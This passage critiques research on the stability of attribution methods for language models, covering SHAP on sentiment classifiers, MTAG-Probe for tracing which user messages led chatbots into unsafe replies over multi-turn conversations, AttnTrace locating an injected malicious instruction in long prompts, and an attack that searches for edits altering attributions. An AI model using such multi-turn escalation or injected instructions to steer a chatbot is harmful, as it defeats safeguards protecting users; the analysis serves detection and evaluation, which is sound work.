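ESS also fell in all six comparisons on test texts, so synonyms probably make the SHAP scores of different reviews slightly less alike. But ESS is a poor measure of whether any one explanation is stable. If an edit reversed the sign of every score in every review, ESS would stay the same, even though every highlight would change colour. It is also unclear why two unrelated positive reviews should have similar scores, since their important words differ and appear in different places.

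Sakib and colleagues report that the fall from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT on SST-2 test sentences is statistically significant ($p = 0.021$, 200 samples), but it is only 0.015 on a scale that goes up to 1. If the test treated pairs that share a review as independent, the evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests.

The scores may not reflect the models' reasoning very well either. Masking the five tokens with the largest SHAP scores lowered BERT's confidence on these sentences by only about 0.02, and RoBERTa's by 0.0025. Five well-chosen tokens should matter much more in sentences this short. SHAP used only 100 evaluations per text, fewer than there are tokens in a typical IMDB review, so sampling error may be large.

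Sakib and colleagues draw contradictory conclusions about DistilBERT, saying that its explanations were the least consistent but also that synonyms affected them less. The similarity score changed very little in absolute terms, but only because it was already close to zero. In relative terms, DistilBERT's score fell the most.

### Finding the evidence in a conversation

Paraphrasing has a clearer effect in work on chatbot safety. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot helps with a harmful request after several messages that may each look innocent. Their program, MTAG-Probe, marks the user's messages and words that led to this outcome. To label the training and test data, they replaced a message or phrase with neutral text and replayed the conversation. If the chatbot's replies became sufficiently safer, they counted the original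 wording as evidence.

MTAG-Probe is a separate trained model, so its highlights are not computed from the chatbot itself, but they do identify words that affect the chatbot's behaviour. Deleting the top-ranked 15% of the user's words and replaying the conversation made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe, compared with 49.5% for deleting random words.

Subramanian and colleagues then paraphrased every user message and tested MTAG-Probe again. They measured F1, which combines how many of the marked items are correct with how many of the correct items are marked:

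| Task | F1, original | F1, paraphrased | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right messages | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| Finding the right words within messages | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

They conclude that choosing among messages is more sensitive to paraphrase than finding the words within one. The evidence for the first half is good. The rank correlation between the messages' scores before and after paraphrasing was also only 0.42. The word-level result is much less informative because most of the assessed text counts as evidence. In a related sample, the share was 82.4% of characters, and a program that marked everything there would have an F1 of

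$$\frac{2 \times 0.824}{1 + 0.824} \approx 0.90$$

A score of 91.4 is barely better than that, so paraphrasing had little real skill to destroy.

The paraphrased conversations kept their original labels. If rewording changed which message persuaded the chatbot, some of MTAG-Probe's new answers may be correct. Replaying the paraphrased conversations with messages removed would show how often rewording had this effect.

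Subramanian and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to compute attributions directly from the chatbots, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the average log-probability of the first unsafe reply. At the character level, the method ranked the evidence no better than chance, with an average precision of 82.5 compared with about 82.4 for a random order. They suggest that gradients measure small local changes, whereas their labels depend on removing whole phrases. The result may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the method and the test, but it is still a poor sign for using Integrated Gradients to find the cause of an unsafe reply.

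### Repeated passages in long prompts

Long prompts often repeat information. This causes problems for leave-one-out because removing one copy changes little while the others remain, as with "tedious" and "dull" in the toy classifier. *AttnTrace* tested this with questions about texts averaging 11,000 words, after inserting the same malicious instruction in five random places. On average, only 17% of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest contained the instruction, compared with 94% for a method that scores each passage separately.

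*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* argues that repetition can also make a wrong attribution look stable. The paper tested GPT-2, a small early decoder, by adding duplicated, paraphrased or reordered passages to prompts, and compared attributions only where the output stayed the same. Scoring each part of the prompt by removing it gave the most stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But in one example, it gave 92% of the credit to the question and only 8% to a passage that could help answer it. Removing the question disrupts almost any answer, so this attribution is stable but doesn't show which passage the model used.

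The paper's alternative, RISE, gives each part of the prompt credit only for information about the output that the rest of the prompt doesn't contain. Its rank correlation was only 0.31. The paper expects this because RISE moves credit away from repeated passages. That explanation is reasonable in principle, but the evidence that RISE's attributions are better is weak. RISE scored worse than attention on a measure of how badly duplicates distort the credit (0.50 versus 0.29, where lower is better), and its results were identical to the removal method's in a second test. RISE also has a flaw similar to leave-one-out's. If two passages are exact duplicates, both get zero credit because neither adds information to the other, even if the answer depends entirely on what they contain.

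Irrelevant text can distort attributions even without repetition. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025) hid relevant information in long irrelevant contexts and tested seven popular attribution methods for large language models. All seven gave noticeable weight to the irrelevant text, and the errors grew as the input became longer.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that its own method, which combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token, is more stable than others. On Phi-3 (14 billion parameters), HETA's token rankings for the active and passive versions of a sentence agreed more closely than those of other methods. When the paper varied the settings that control how randomly Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) chooses its words, HETA's scores on three tests of attribution quality changed by less than 1%, while those of other methods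 changed by 2.1% to 3.4%. These changes are all small, and an average quality score can stay the same even if the highlighted tokens change.

One of the three tests also has a problem. It scales the total credit to 1, then subtracts the credit on an irrelevant passage from the credit on the relevant one. HETA's scores can't be negative, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 5.1 for HETA on Llama.

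### Searching for the worst edit to a prompt

No published attack appears to search for the text edit that most changes the token attributions of a large generative model. The attack on classifiers could be adapted with a small change, by requiring each edit to preserve the model's answer instead of the predicted class. This condition is very strict for long answers, because even a harmless edit to the prompt is likely to change at least one word of the response. It would be easier to start with labels or short answers.

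TEF would need a manageable amount of computation for a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. Leave-one-out takes 101 runs of the model to explain a 100-word text, so the roughly 325 explanations that TEF needs at a cap of 15% would take about 33,000 runs. If the model has 8 billion parameters and gives a one-word answer, a research group could do this for enough texts to compare the worst edits with random ones.
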